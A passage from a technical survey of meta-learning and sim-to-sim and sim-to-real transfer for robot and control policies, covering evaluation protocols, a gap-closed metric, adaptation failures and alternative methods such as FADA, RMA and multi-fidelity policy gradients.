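| ReBAL | Simulation | Hidden state | Same objective, learned update rule |
| Off-road vehicle | Real driving | Mix of last-layer weights | Trains through filter updates |
| FAMLE | Simulation | All weights and an input vector | Uses Reptile |
| Kalman filter for the puck | Simulation | Estimate of the dynamics | Trains through filter updates |
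| MetaPusher | Simulation | All weights | Uses MAML |
| Simulation Distillation | Simulation | Dynamics network | Shares only the aim |
| Prior-Informed Adaptation | Two simulators and real driving | Whole model | Shares only the aim |

### When better predictions don't improve the result

The off-road vehicle shows why prediction error can't replace a measurement of performance. Its developers also moved the model, trained on real driving, into a simulator with different vehicle equations, and ran each method 25 times on each of four maps. Averaged over the maps, adaptation without meta-training reduced the prediction error from 8.0 to 4.5 metres, and meta-trained adaptation reduced it to 3.4. But the vehicle took an average of 70 seconds to finish, compared with 61 without adaptation, and spent 3.3 seconds beyond its rollover limit, compared with 4.8. The more accurate model made the vehicle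 safer but slower, and whether that is an improvement depends on how the reward weighs speed against safety.

An engineer can record prediction errors throughout deployment without measuring reward, and use them to notice changes in the dynamics. Measuring the adaptation gain still requires scored rollouts, using the same planner before and after the updates.

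## Measuring transfer from one simulator to another

Scored rollouts are hard to collect on a robot, so researchers often use a second simulator as the target. They adapt the starting policy there, using only as many rollouts as would be practical on the robot, and measure the adaptation gain.

### What a second simulator can stand in for

Moving a policy to a second physics engine is closer to real deployment than changing the friction within one simulator, because the two engines differ in many ways that the engineer didn't pick. Unlike reality, the second simulator can repeat the same conditions for every method. Müller and Sabatelli (2023) used a second simulator in *Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control*, partly because traffic on a real street never repeats, which makes comparing two controllers less precise.

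Testing a policy in a second physics engine can show that it is fragile before it reaches hardware. *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025) took policies for grasping objects held by a person and moved them from Bullet to Isaac Gym. The success rate of GA-DDPG, an earlier method, fell below 20%. The paper's new method also performed worse, partly because one component started the grasp at the wrong moment.

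Success in a second simulator shows that the policy doesn't depend on quirks of the first, but it gives little information about errors that both simulators share. If both model motors as responding instantly, for example, the test can't show how the policy copes with real motor lag. Failure is also ambiguous, because the second simulator may model the robot less accurately than the first. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026) points out that parameters fitted for one simulator may not carry over to another, because the solvers differ.

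A simulator used to choose between methods only has to rank them in the same order as the real system. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) describes a correlation coefficient to measure this. *Physical AI* adds a measure that penalises a simulator for putting two policies in the wrong order. The penalty grows with the gap between their real success rates.

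Some recent results are encouraging. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn partly from human demonstrations, compared four methods on four tasks in simulation and on hardware. Success in simulation strongly predicted success on hardware, though somewhat less strongly when training included the human demonstrations. In *SimEX*, Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents develop robot skills in simulation and refine them on the robot. The researchers compared methods between simulators before testing on hardware, where their own method succeeded in 26 of 30 trials and the strongest baseline succeeded in 3.

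Predicting the real success rate requires some real trials. According to *Physical AI*, a few matched pairs of real and simulated trials can be used to estimate the simulator's bias and correct the results of many simulated trials. This reduces the hardware trials needed for a given precision by 20–25%. Engineers have to recheck the correction when the conditions or the policy change, including after adaptation, which changes the policy.

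### A test protocol

A convincing test of adaptation between simulators needs the following:

1. **A simulator held out completely.** Nobody uses it to choose training ranges, step sizes or stopping times.
2. **A fixed adaptation budget.** Every method gets the same number of target rollouts, including any it uses for calibration.
3. **A specialist.** This is an ordinary policy trained in the target simulator until it stops improving, and its return serves as the ceiling.
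4. **A domain-randomised baseline, tested before and after adaptation.** It gets the same rollouts as the MAML policy, and a step size tuned for it in a separate validation simulator.
5. **Fresh rollouts for scoring.** The rollouts behind an update don't count towards the adapted return.
6. **Several seeds.** The whole process, including meta-training, runs several times with different random numbers.

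Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Sim2Signal*, a traffic-light benchmark with ten road networks. Every method starts from the same pretrained controller and gets at most 300 episodes, of which at most 100 can run in the target simulator. The team first adjusted the vehicles in the two simulators until a controller produced similar travel times in both. They then introduced one difference at a time, such as a faulty sensor or a delay before the lights change, so that they could attribute any loss in performance to that difference.

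Matching the simulators in this way helps identify which difference between them hurts transfer. It is less useful for testing whether a policy works in an unfamiliar engine, because it removes some of the unfamiliarity.

The benchmark is weaker on scoring. For most of its tests, Al Rafi and colleagues report the five best checkpoints, a rule they call deliberately generous, and each value in their main comparison of networks comes from a single run.

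A randomised baseline can be built from the MAML code by setting the inner step size and the policy offset to zero, as in *NoRML*. This prevents small differences between two programs from affecting the comparison. It also matters how the baseline performs with adaptation. In *Provably Efficient Model-based Policy Adaptation* (2020), domain randomisation alone worked well when the target lay within 70–130% of the normal values but didn't help far outside that range. Randomisation followed by the paper's model-based adaptation usually gave the best results.

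Both meta-training and adaptation need to be repeated. Ten adaptation runs from one starting policy show how much the results depend on chance in the target rollouts, but not whether a second round of meta-training would produce an equally good starting policy.

### The fraction of the gap closed

The adaptation gain doesn't reveal how much improvement was possible. Dividing it by the distance to the specialist does. Let $J_{\text{spec}}$ be the specialist's return and $J_{\text{ref}}$ the return of some policy before adaptation. The *fraction of the gap closed* is

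$$F = \frac{J_{M^*}(\theta') - J_{\text{ref}}}{J_{\text{spec}} - J_{\text{ref}}}$$

Suppose a MAML policy returns 40 on arrival in the target and 70 after adaptation, and the specialist returns 90. With the policy's own starting return as the reference, adaptation has closed

$$\frac{70 - 40}{90 - 40} = 60\%$$

of the gap. Now suppose a domain-randomised policy returns 60 in the same simulator without any adaptation. An engineer could have had that 60 for free, so the MAML policy has closed only

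$$\frac{70 - 60}{90 - 60} = 33\%$$

of the gap that remained.

The choice of reference can reverse a ranking. If the randomised policy reaches 75 after the same number of rollouts, it has closed 50% of its own gap, which looks worse than MAML's 60% although its final return is higher. With 60 as the reference for both, the figures are 50% for the randomised policy and 33% for MAML, which matches the order of their final returns. A comparison should therefore use the best unadapted policy as the reference for every method.

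Another way to score transfer is to divide the adapted policy's return by that of a policy trained only in the target, as Mehta and colleagues did in their benchmark of calibration methods. This gives 78% in the example. However, the percentage depends on where the reward scale starts. Adding a constant bonus of 100 to every rollout raises it to 89% without changing either policy's behaviour, while the fraction of the gap closed stays at 60%.

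The fraction is very sensitive to error when the reference and specialist returns are close. If the reference is 88 and the specialist 90, an error of two points in the adapted return moves the fraction by 100 percentage points. An undertrained specialist raises every method's fraction and can push it above 100%. Averaging can hide a large spread between seeds. With a reference of 40 and a specialist of 90, five seeds that return 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 after adaptation have an average fraction of 60%, but the individual runs range from 20% to 100%. It's best to publish the raw returns next to the fraction.

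An average over different targets also hides how much the results vary between them. Al Rafi and colleagues found that the size of a performance loss didn't predict how much of it a method could recover. A delay before the lights changed caused the largest losses, but methods that predicted the delayed traffic state removed most of them. At the least congested intersection, there was little to recover, and the best method did no better than leaving the controller unchanged.

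### Direct tests of MAML

Direct tests of MAML between simulators are scarce. In robotics, there seems to be no published study that trains a MAML policy in one physics engine, adapts it in another, and compares it with a specialist trained in the second engine as an upper bound. The off-road vehicle study moved to a simulator with different equations, but it adapted a dynamics model rather than a policy. Al Rafi and colleagues tested 18 methods, but MAML was not among them.

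The closest match is Müller and Sabatelli's traffic-light study, in which they trained controllers for an intersection in Lemgo, Germany, in the SUMO simulator and tested them in VISSIM, a professional traffic simulator. The two simulations differ structurally. VISSIM uses a model of how drivers follow each other that training never included, and the shape of the intersection differs slightly because one version came from OpenStreetMap and the other from satellite images.

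Training varied the drivers' behaviour, the vehicles, the amount of traffic and the sensor noise. The reward penalises queues and waiting times. The team then tested each controller under three settings of sensor noise, with five simulated hours of traffic per setting, and gave the MAML policy five episodes to adapt. The table shows the average reward, where values nearer zero are better:

| Controller | Noise A | Noise B | Noise C | Average |
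|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −1222 | −1186 | −1130 | −1180 |
| Domain randomisation | −846 | −794 | −848 | −829 |
| MAML before adaptation | −686 | −719 | −702 | −703 |
| MAML after adaptation | −781 | −708 | −658 | −716 |

MAML had the best results, but adaptation was not the reason. The updates lowered the average by 13, helping a little in setting B and more in C but doing harm in A. Müller and Sabatelli suspect that the reward signal was the cause. In training, the simulator calculated the reward from the true traffic, but in the target the policy had to learn from rewards based on noisy sensors. Noisy rewards can produce bad updates, and a starting policy that responds strongly to small updates will respond strongly to those too.

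The strong result before adaptation is surprising, since MAML usually lowers zero-shot performance somewhat. The training conditions may explain it. MAML failed to learn from hour-long episodes despite extensive tuning, so Müller and Sabatelli trained it on half-hour episodes with random starting times, while the other controllers kept the full hour. Vehicles waited less under MAML than under domain randomisation (98 seconds against 137), but pedestrians waited longer (4.9 seconds against 3.4). The study reports repeated test episodes but no repeated training runs, so the difference could partly reflect one unusually good run.

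The fraction of the gap closed is unknown because VISSIM was too slow to train a specialist in. The randomised policy also did not get five episodes to adapt. Müller and Sabatelli argue that a policy that transfers to a simulator as realistic as VISSIM would very likely perform similarly on the street. Their experiment can't support that claim because it did not include a test on a real street.

An energy study tested transfer by changing the model's level of detail rather than the simulator. In *Using Meta Reinforcement Learning to Bridge the Gap between Simulation and Experiment*, Jang, Spangher and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to set energy prices that encourage office workers to use less electricity at expensive times. In training, simulated workers responded to prices through simple formulas. In the target environment, some of their demand was fixed, some could be cut, and some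 could be moved to another hour.

Over five trials, the policy that started from MAML ended with energy costs about 40% lower than one that started from random weights. In fewer than two simulated days, it outperformed the other policy's result after 100 days. More meta-training did not always help. Learning on the target was less stable after 50 rounds, and performance improved with further rounds but fell again at 200.

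Jang and colleagues compared MAML only with random initial weights, so ordinary pretraining on the same simple workers might have done just as well. Their results also show why the ceiling must be chosen carefully. The policy that started from random weights had trained only on the target and had apparently stopped improving, so an engineer would normally consider it a finished specialist. If that policy were used as the ceiling, MAML would have closed more than 100% of the gap.

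### Five address layouts and a sixth

Computer networks allow a very controlled shift, in which only the machines' addresses change. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a network-security simulator on five versions of one network that differed only in these addresses. They then tested the agents on a sixth version with new addresses.

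MAML and Reptile could learn from 150 episodes on the sixth layout, in three updates of 50, before 350 episodes of scoring. The other agents had to work without updates:

| Agent | Updates on the sixth layout | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted large language model | No | 95% |
| Q-learning on machine roles instead of addresses | No | 66% |
| Language model with smaller fine-tuned models | No | 52% |
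| MAML | Yes | 40% |
| Random choices | No | 6% |
| Reptile | Yes | 3% |
| Deep Q-learning, two versions | No | 2–3% |
| Deep Q-learning on text embeddings | No | 0% |

(Q-learning trains an agent to estimate the return of each available action.)

Ignoring the addresses worked better than adapting to this shift. The role-based agent ignored them by design and succeeded far more often than MAML, without any training on the new layout. It had nothing to relearn because the task did not depend on the addresses.

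The 40% is hard to interpret because Ondřej and colleagues report the MAML agent's success on the sixth layout only after adaptation. The contribution of the 150 episodes is therefore unknown. Comparing MAML with deep Q-learning doesn't isolate that contribution, because MAML trained for 100,000 episodes and deep Q-learning for 5,000. Both received the same inputs, which contained no addresses, so it is also unclear why deep Q-learning failed on the new layout.

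The comparison also lacked a well-trained specialist. Deep Q-learning agents trained for 1,000 episodes on one layout and tested on the same layout succeeded in 25% or 35% of episodes, depending on the version. They scored below the adapted policy, so their results can't serve as an upper bound for it. Ondřej and colleagues acknowledge that the agents had unequal computation and privileges, and that one unseen layout is a narrow test.

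### FADA, a few-shot method without MAML

Work on robots provides better evidence for adaptation between physics engines, though it uses a different method. *FADA* (Xie, Sobanbabu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies for two humanoid robots in IsaacSim and adapted them in MuJoCo with about two minutes of data.

FADA splits the policy into two networks. A *planner* takes the command and the recent sensor readings, and predicts how the robot's own readings should develop over the next six time steps. An *inverse dynamics model* then works out which action would produce that movement. Both learn in simulation from an expert policy that has access to information the real robot lacks. Adaptation goes as follows:

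1. Run the unadapted policy on the target for about 6,000 time steps, and record the actions and the sensor readings.
2. Keep the planner fixed.
3. Train the inverse dynamics model to predict each recorded action from the movement that followed it.

If a heavy load makes the robot's knee bend further than planned, the recording still contains a correct example, because it shows which command produces that bend under that load. The method therefore needs neither a reward nor good performance. It assumes that a load changes the commands a movement requires but not the movement itself.

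Over five tasks in MuJoCo, adaptation reduced the normalised error by an average of 24.7% compared with the unadapted version of the same policy, and by 26.8% compared with a policy that adapts through its memory of recent events. One task, in which the robot walks against a constant pull, raises the second average considerably. The reduction was 65% on that task and averaged about 17% on the other four.

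Performance depended heavily on what Xie and colleagues updated. They used the same amount of target data to update a baseline that predicted both observations and actions with one shared network. They trained it to predict future observations better, but its performance fell on all five tasks. Updating every weight of the inverse dynamics model raised its error by 10–29% on three tasks, while training a small set of added weights, known as low-rank adapters, lowered it by 12–15% on the same tasks.

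Xie and colleagues also looked for the point where adaptation stops working. Training had included torso loads of up to 6 kg. With 20 kg, the unadapted robot survived for 43% of the commanded time and the adapted one for 94%. With 30 kg, the robot fell too soon for them to collect useful data. A model adapted at 10 kg kept about 90% of the improvement at 5 and 15 kg, so the adaptation was not specific to one load.

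FADA reduces error by 24.7%, but we can't tell how much of the gap to a specialist this closes, because nobody trained a specialist in MuJoCo. With an unadapted error of 1, FADA has closed about half the gap if a specialist could reach 0.5, and about 82% if the best possible error is 0.7.

The simulator test was a good guide to the hardware results in this case, as they were of a similar size, although the two sets of tasks were not identical. On three hardware tasks with payloads or soft ground, the error fell by an average of 27.4%, and on two others the average success rate rose from 20% to 90%, with five trials per task. A natural next experiment would be to give a MAML policy the same two minutes in MuJoCo, plus the reward it needs.

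### When observations and actions don't match

All these tests assume that the policy can run in the target. MAML updates the starting weights, so the network must keep the same shape. Suppose one simulator describes a robot with 30 numbers and another with 45. A network whose first layer has 100 units needs 3,000 input weights in the first simulator and 4,500 in the second, so no single set of starting weights fits both. Filling the missing inputs with zeros makes the shapes match, but input 12 may still be a knee angle in one simulator and a foot force in the other.

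Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, studied this problem with network-security simulators that describe similar tasks in different terms. Their policy learned in one simulator, CyberWheel, and had to work in others without further training. Hand-written rules translated the target's observations into a shared format and the policy's choices into actions that the target accepts. A learned *encoder* could then adjust the translated observations so that the two simulators produced similar ranges of values. The success rates were:

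| Method | NetSecGame | CyberBattleSim |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.2% | 0% |
| Padding to the right size | 13.5% | not given |
| Translation rules | 47.4% | 0% |
| Translation rules and encoder | 45.2% | 100% |

The rules were enough in NetSecGame, which resembles the training simulator. In CyberBattleSim, a policy with only the rules did almost nothing because its inputs had the right size but the wrong meaning. The 100% result comes from only 20 episodes on one fixed layout, so it shows that transfer is possible but not how reliable it is.

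The encoder also lowered the success rate in the training simulator from 99.1% to 60.5%. This reduced the drop on moving to NetSecGame from 52 percentage points to 15, although the policy did slightly worse there than with rules alone. A smaller sim-to-sim gap does not show better transfer if it comes from poorer performance in the training simulator. Saika and colleagues call their transfer "zero-shot", but the encoder learned from observations collected in both simulators.

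The same action can move a robot differently in two simulators, even when both model the same machine. Morgenstein and colleagues trained a walking policy for the Apollo humanoid in IsaacLab, using a simplified body and a soft joint controller. Their MuJoCo model included the full leg linkages and a much stiffer controller, so the same policy output would have produced a different movement. They trained a network to predict the robot's next pose in IsaacLab, then trained a new policy in MuJoCo to follow the predicted poses. The new policy ran on the real robot without further training. This method avoids the mismatch but requires another full round of training, whereas MAML would need a few updates.

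For most MAML tests, an engineer has to write a translation layer between the simulators and keep it fixed while the policy adapts. Mistakes in that layer can distort the results. If it swaps two motors or reverses the sign of a joint angle, the unadapted policy performs very badly, and a few updates may repair much of the damage. The test results then show a large adaptation gain that has nothing to do with physics. Engineers can catch most of these errors before the test by moving one joint at a time in both simulators and comparing the readings.

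## Diagnosing failed adaptation and choosing an alternative

If adaptation fails even though the translation between two simulators is correct, comparing the returns before and after each update usually narrows down the cause. Most of the checks below need many rollouts, so it makes sense to run them in a second simulator before using the robot.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Return falls after an update | The step is too large for the target | Repeat the update from the same rollouts with a half and a quarter of the step size |
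| Return falls after an update | The starting policy was already close to its best there | Compare its return with a specialist's |
| No change after an update | Every rollout earned the same reward, so the gradient is zero | Look at the spread of the returns and the size of the gradient |
| No change after an update | The loss is too flat for the step size | Repeat the update with two and four times the step size |
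| Gain in simulation only | The target's rewards are noisier, or its dynamics are out of range | Add the target's sensor noise to the simulated rewards and see whether the gain disappears |
| Runs diverge from one another | Each update follows the noise in its own rollouts | Split a batch in half and compare the two gradients |

The last check also gives a rough estimate of how many rollouts an update needs. Suppose a batch of 20 rollouts is split at random into two halves, and the cosine similarity between the halves' gradients averages 0.1 over several splits. The squared length of the noise in each ten-rollout gradient is then about nine times that of the true gradient. A gradient would have to be averaged over around 90 rollouts just to make the noise and the true gradient equal in length. Noise of this kind probably contributed to the drift of the domain-randomised hockey-puck policies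 and to the failure of policy-gradient MAML on the Minitaur.

### When a step overshoots

The worked example of MAML had two training environments, whose losses had second derivatives of 1 and 4, and an inner step size of 0.2. Suppose the target's loss is

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}a(\theta - c)^2$$

where $c$ is the ideal parameter and $a$ is the curvature. The slope is $a(\theta - c)$, so an inner step turns the error $\theta - c$ into $(1 - 0.2a)(\theta - c)$ and multiplies the loss by $(1 - 0.2a)^2$:

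| Curvature $a$ | Loss after one step, as a multiple of the original | After five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (in training) | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 4 (in training) | 0.04 | almost 0 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 1.96 | 29 |

When $a$ is between 5 and 10, the step overshoots the ideal but ends closer to it than before. Above 10, it ends further away, and every later step increases the error again. The factor by which each step multiplies the loss doesn't depend on where the policy starts, so a better starting policy lowers the initial loss but can't stop the growth. A smaller step size can stop it. Reducing the step size to 0.1 lowers the factor at $a = 12$ from 1.96 to 0.04, but progress is slower where the loss is flat (at $a = 1$, the factor rises from 0.64 to 0.81).

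For the sliding box, halving the friction doubles the curvature. If the step size is ideal for a friction coefficient of 0.2, the lowest in training, updates make the policy worse once friction falls below 0.1, so targets more slippery than any in training are the dangerous ones. On a table much rougher than those in training, the same step barely changes the policy, which looks like the "no change" symptom.

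A real policy has many parameters, and the loss can curve sharply in one direction and gently in another. Suppose a direction with curvature 1 contributes 1.0 to the initial loss, and a direction with curvature 12 contributes 0.1. The total loss starts at 1.10, then becomes 0.84, 0.79, 1.02 and 1.64 after successive updates. The first two updates reduce the loss, but the next two raise it above its starting value, so an early improvement doesn't guarantee that the step size is safe.

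### Updates that hurt familiar tasks

An update can also lower the return well inside the training range. Deleu and Bengio (2018), in *The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, repeated the 2017 speed tests on the simulated cheetah and ant, comparing returns before and after one update of about 20 rollouts at each target speed. The return rose at most speeds, including some outside the training range, but fell significantly between 0.6 and 1.1 for the cheetah and between 0.6 and 1.6 for the ant. Training sampled speeds uniformly from 0 to 2 for the cheetah and from 0 to 3 for the ant, so the return fell on about a quarter of the cheetah's training tasks and a third of the ant's.

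The starting policy already did best at these speeds. Deleu and Bengio suspect that it had specialised in them, leaving the update nothing to improve. Near the maximum return, the true gradient is also close to zero, so the update probably follows noise. MAML's objective permits this because it depends only on the average return after adaptation, so a large gain at high speeds can outweigh a loss at moderate ones.

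One proposed constraint requires that, with high probability, the return stays the same or rises on nearly all tasks. In early experiments, adding it did not significantly reduce the problem.

One safeguard is to measure the updated policy and restore the old parameters if it is worse, but this takes many rollouts. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 10 and an update lowers the average by 5. Estimating that difference with a standard error of 2.5 takes 32 rollouts of each policy. The rollouts used to compute the update can count towards the old policy's 32, but the new policy needs its own, and the Minitaur's entire budget was 50 rollouts. With so few, the check will detect only a very large drop in return.

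### Whether meta-trained agents keep learning

A *consistent* learning method would find the best solution to any task given unlimited data. Researchers usually count MAML as consistent because it adapts by gradient descent. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this theoretical property helps on unfamiliar tasks with limited data.

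Xiong and colleagues compared MAML with two methods that normally keep their weights fixed on the target. RL² uses a recurrent policy whose hidden state summarises the actions and rewards so far. VariBAD trains a separate network to predict how the environment behaves and passes that network's summary to the policy. They also tested versions of both methods that continued to update all their weights.

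Their *consistency score* is

$$\frac{J_{\text{adapted}} - J_{\text{untrained}}}{J_{\text{scratch}} - J_{\text{untrained}}}$$

where $J_{\text{scratch}}$ is the return of an agent trained from random weights on the target task with the same budget. A score of 1 means that meta-training did no lasting harm, and 0 means that the agent ended up no better than an untrained one. The average scores on tasks outside the training range were:

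| Method | Navigation | Navigation, sparse reward | Cheetah, new speeds | Cheetah, speed to direction | Cheetah to ant and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL², fixed weights | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL², updated | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, fixed weights | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, updated | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

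With fixed weights, both memory-based methods were nearly useless outside their training range. Gradient updates recovered most of the lost performance, and VariBAD with updates did about as well as MAML on three of the five tests. So an engineer who wants to be able to train on the target doesn't have to choose MAML. However, updating VariBAD on tasks inside the training range sometimes caused a dip in performance, so it is better to turn on updates only when the target looks unfamiliar.

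MAML showed an extreme case of the "no change" symptom in the sparse version of the navigation task, where the agent got a reward only near the goal. A policy trained on goals to the left kept exploring to the left and never found a goal on the right. It received zero reward in every rollout, so its gradients stayed at exactly zero for the whole adaptation period. More rollouts can't fix this, but a reward for partial progress or a more random starting policy might.

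These scores are weak evidence about fast adaptation. The agents had 2 million time steps (10,000 rollouts) to learn a new cheetah speed, and each result averages only three training runs. Most of the tests changed the goal or the reward, and the one that changed the dynamics replaced the whole body. The scores show that MAML can usually recover from an unfamiliar target given thousands of rollouts, but a robot may have only 50 rollouts available.

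### Ordinary fine-tuning after varied training

If thousands of rollouts are available, meta-training may be unnecessary. An engineer can train one policy on every environment in the family and then continue ordinary training on the target. In *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) found that this approach matched or outperformed three meta-learning methods on three sets of image-based tasks. It was also simpler and took less computation.

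The three methods were Reptile (used in place of MAML), RL² and PEARL. PEARL adapts by updating a short context vector for the policy instead of the weights. A network called the *encoder* produces this vector from recent experience.

- **Coinrun**, a video game with obstacles. After training on up to 10,000 levels, the agents had 2 million time steps on each of 20 new ones. Fine-tuning learned fastest and reached the highest scores. Reptile improved less, and RL² didn't improve.
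- **RLBench**, a set of tasks for a simulated arm. After training on ten tasks, fine-tuning and Reptile did equally well on an unseen one. PEARL did much worse.
- **Atari games.** After training on up to ten games, none of the methods had a consistent advantage over learning a new game from scratch.

This result is weaker evidence against using MAML across a simulator gap than it appears. Mandi and colleagues deliberately chose distinct tasks. They class a change in friction as a variation of one task, and they accept that meta-learning has worked on such variations. Their agents could also recognise each task from a single image, so PEARL had little to gain from learning to use its context vector. The vector would be much more useful to a robot on a table with unknown friction. In addition, 2 million time steps would equal 4,000 of the Minitaur's three-second rollouts.

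Gao and Sener's comparison provides better evidence about changes in dynamics. Domain randomisation followed by ordinary updates matched or beat MAML on both families with varied physical parameters. In most of their environments, MAML did better with trust-region policy optimisation than with PPO. They suspect this is because the trust-region method strictly enforces its limit on each change to the policy, which is more useful when the gradients are noisy. A repeat of the comparison that uses only PPO may therefore understate MAML's performance.

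*Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation* (2023), a later study of imitation learning, offers similar evidence. It covers three simulated robots, with 1 to 50 examples for adaptation, and concludes that fine-tuning may be more practical when more examples are available, because it avoids computationally intensive meta-training. Ordinary training on many environments followed much the same trend as meta-learning and beat fine-tuning from a single standard environment. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the variety of training environments, which domain randomisation also provides. But copying an expert's actions gives a much cleaner training signal than a few noisy returns, so the study doesn't establish whether the same holds for policy gradients.

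### Policies that infer the environment as they act

A policy with a memory adapts while it runs, without anyone collecting a batch of rollouts, computing a gradient or choosing a step size, so it can't overshoot in the way described above. It needs a reward on the target only if the reward is one of its inputs, as in RL².

In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained two networks entirely in simulation. A base policy learns to walk with a short description of the environment as an extra input. An adaptation module then learns to estimate that description from recent states and actions, since the real robot can't measure it directly. The two networks ran without fine-tuning on a four-legged A1 robot, which they controlled on sand, stairs, pebbles, long vegetation and slippery ground.

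Such policies typically remember only a few hundred milliseconds. That may be enough to notice soft ground, but not to work out how to walk with an unfamiliar body. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) used a transformer with a much longer memory. A six-layer version can draw on up to 896 time steps, or about 18 seconds. The policy also keeps its memory after a fall, so the robot can use a failed attempt to improve the next one. They trained the policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with legs or wheels.

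They then tested it in simulation on models of ten commercial and research robots that it had never controlled, with 1,000 environments for each. The score is the average distance covered towards a goal, where 1 is the maximum:

| Policy | Average over ten robots | TRON1 (two legs, no ankles) |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, no preparation | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
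| Recurrent network with the same training | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Short memory, but given the robot's measurements | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Specialist trained on that robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |

On TRON1, five seconds of practice closed 69% of the gap between the unprepared policy and the specialist. The recurrent network's poor score shows that adding a memory isn't enough, because the memory's design and length also matter.

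On real robots, the policy recovered from changes that were not included in training. When Liu and colleagues locked one knee of a four-legged Go2, it tipped forwards, then shifted its weight and walked on three legs within two or three seconds. After they cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds, then moved forwards by taking larger swings with its thighs. A two-legged configuration without ankle motors fell on its first trial and walked steadily on its third. These demonstrations don't include success rates over repeated trials, and the study has no MAML baseline.

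The results seem to contradict the poor scores of fixed-weight methods in the consistency tests. The breadth of training most likely explains the difference. An agent trained only on goals to the left can succeed without learning to search, but one trained on 100,000 robot bodies has to learn how to work out what its commands do. This approach takes about 500 times as much computation as a specialist and requires a hand-written generator of plausible robots. An engineer with one robot and an uncertain friction coefficient needs much less variety.

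### One policy trained on everything

Domain randomisation without updates has also become more capable since MAML's early robot tests. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid entirely in simulation to open doors using a colour camera and its joint sensors. They varied the door type and size, handle position, hinge and latch resistance, surface textures and lighting.

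On real doors it had never seen, the robot succeeded in 83% of trials, compared with 80% when experienced human operators controlled it and 60% when inexperienced ones did. The policy was also 23–32% faster than the operators. In a separate test on lever doors that the robot pushes open, full visual randomisation raised the success rate from 10.8% to 85.8%.

Opening a door suits a fixed policy because the robot gets feedback while it acts. If the hinge is stiff, the door moves less than expected and the robot can push harder. The policy also has a recurrent network, so it may infer some of the door's properties from recent observations. The experiment shows that a policy can handle a large gap between simulation and reality without updating its weights, though it may need memory to do so.

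### Adding simulated rollouts to target rollouts

When an update on the target is necessary but rollouts are scarce, the simulator can still help after training. Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, use simulated rollouts to remove noise from a gradient that comes from the target. Their method, multi-fidelity policy gradients, works as follows:

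1. Run a few rollouts on the target, and save the initial state and the random numbers behind each action.
2. Run a simulated twin of each rollout, with the same initial state and the same random numbers.
3. Run many more simulated rollouts to find the average gradient in the simulator.
4. Correct each target rollout by the amount that its twin deviated from that average.

If $x$ is a target rollout's contribution to the gradient, $y$ is its twin's, and $\bar{y}$ is the simulated average, the corrected contribution is

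$$z = x - k\,(y - \bar{y})$$

where the coefficient $k$ depends on how strongly $x$ and $y$ are correlated. Suppose $k$ is 1, $x$ is 5, $y$ is 4 and $\bar{y}$ is 1. The twin came out 3 too high because of its particular random numbers, so the target rollout probably did too, and the corrected value is 2.

Even a badly wrong simulator doesn't bias the result, because $y - \bar{y}$ averages to zero. With the best $k$ and a well-estimated $\bar{y}$, the variance falls to $1 - \rho^2$ of its original value, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $x$ and $y$. At a correlation of 0.9 that is 0.19, so 20 target rollouts give the same precision as about 105 would without the simulator, compared with about 27 at a correlation of 0.5. The sign of the correlation doesn't matter, which helps explain why the method still worked in a test where the simulator's rewards were the exact opposite of the target's.

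Liu, Neary and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, with 20 training runs per setting. When the difference in dynamics was mild to moderate and the simulated data was not harmful, only this method, among those compared, consistently improved on training with target data alone. When the simulated data was harmful, its performance fell less than that of the other methods. It probably helps less on long rollouts with many contacts, because the simulated twin soon stumbles at different moments from the real robot, which lowers the correlation between their rollouts.

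Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, applied the same correction to a critic's predicted returns. They pretrained policies in a simulator, then fine-tuned them in an altered version of it. For a simulated ant and a two-legged walker, mixing data from the two versions worked about as well as the correction when the gap between them was small or medium, but the correction was clearly better when the gap was large. In a separate test of predicted returns, mixing was more accurate with the least target data, but the correction was more accurate beyond about 2,000 samples.

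Both methods need a reward on the target and a simulator that can start from a chosen state. The first method sets only the initial state of each rollout, but Hemo and colleagues' method has to reset the simulator to every state the robot visits, which is difficult if the sensors don't measure the full state. Neither study used a physical robot or a MAML starting policy. However, MAML's inner step uses an ordinary policy gradient, so multi-fidelity rollouts could make that gradient less noisy without changing the rest of MAML.

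### Learning after deployment

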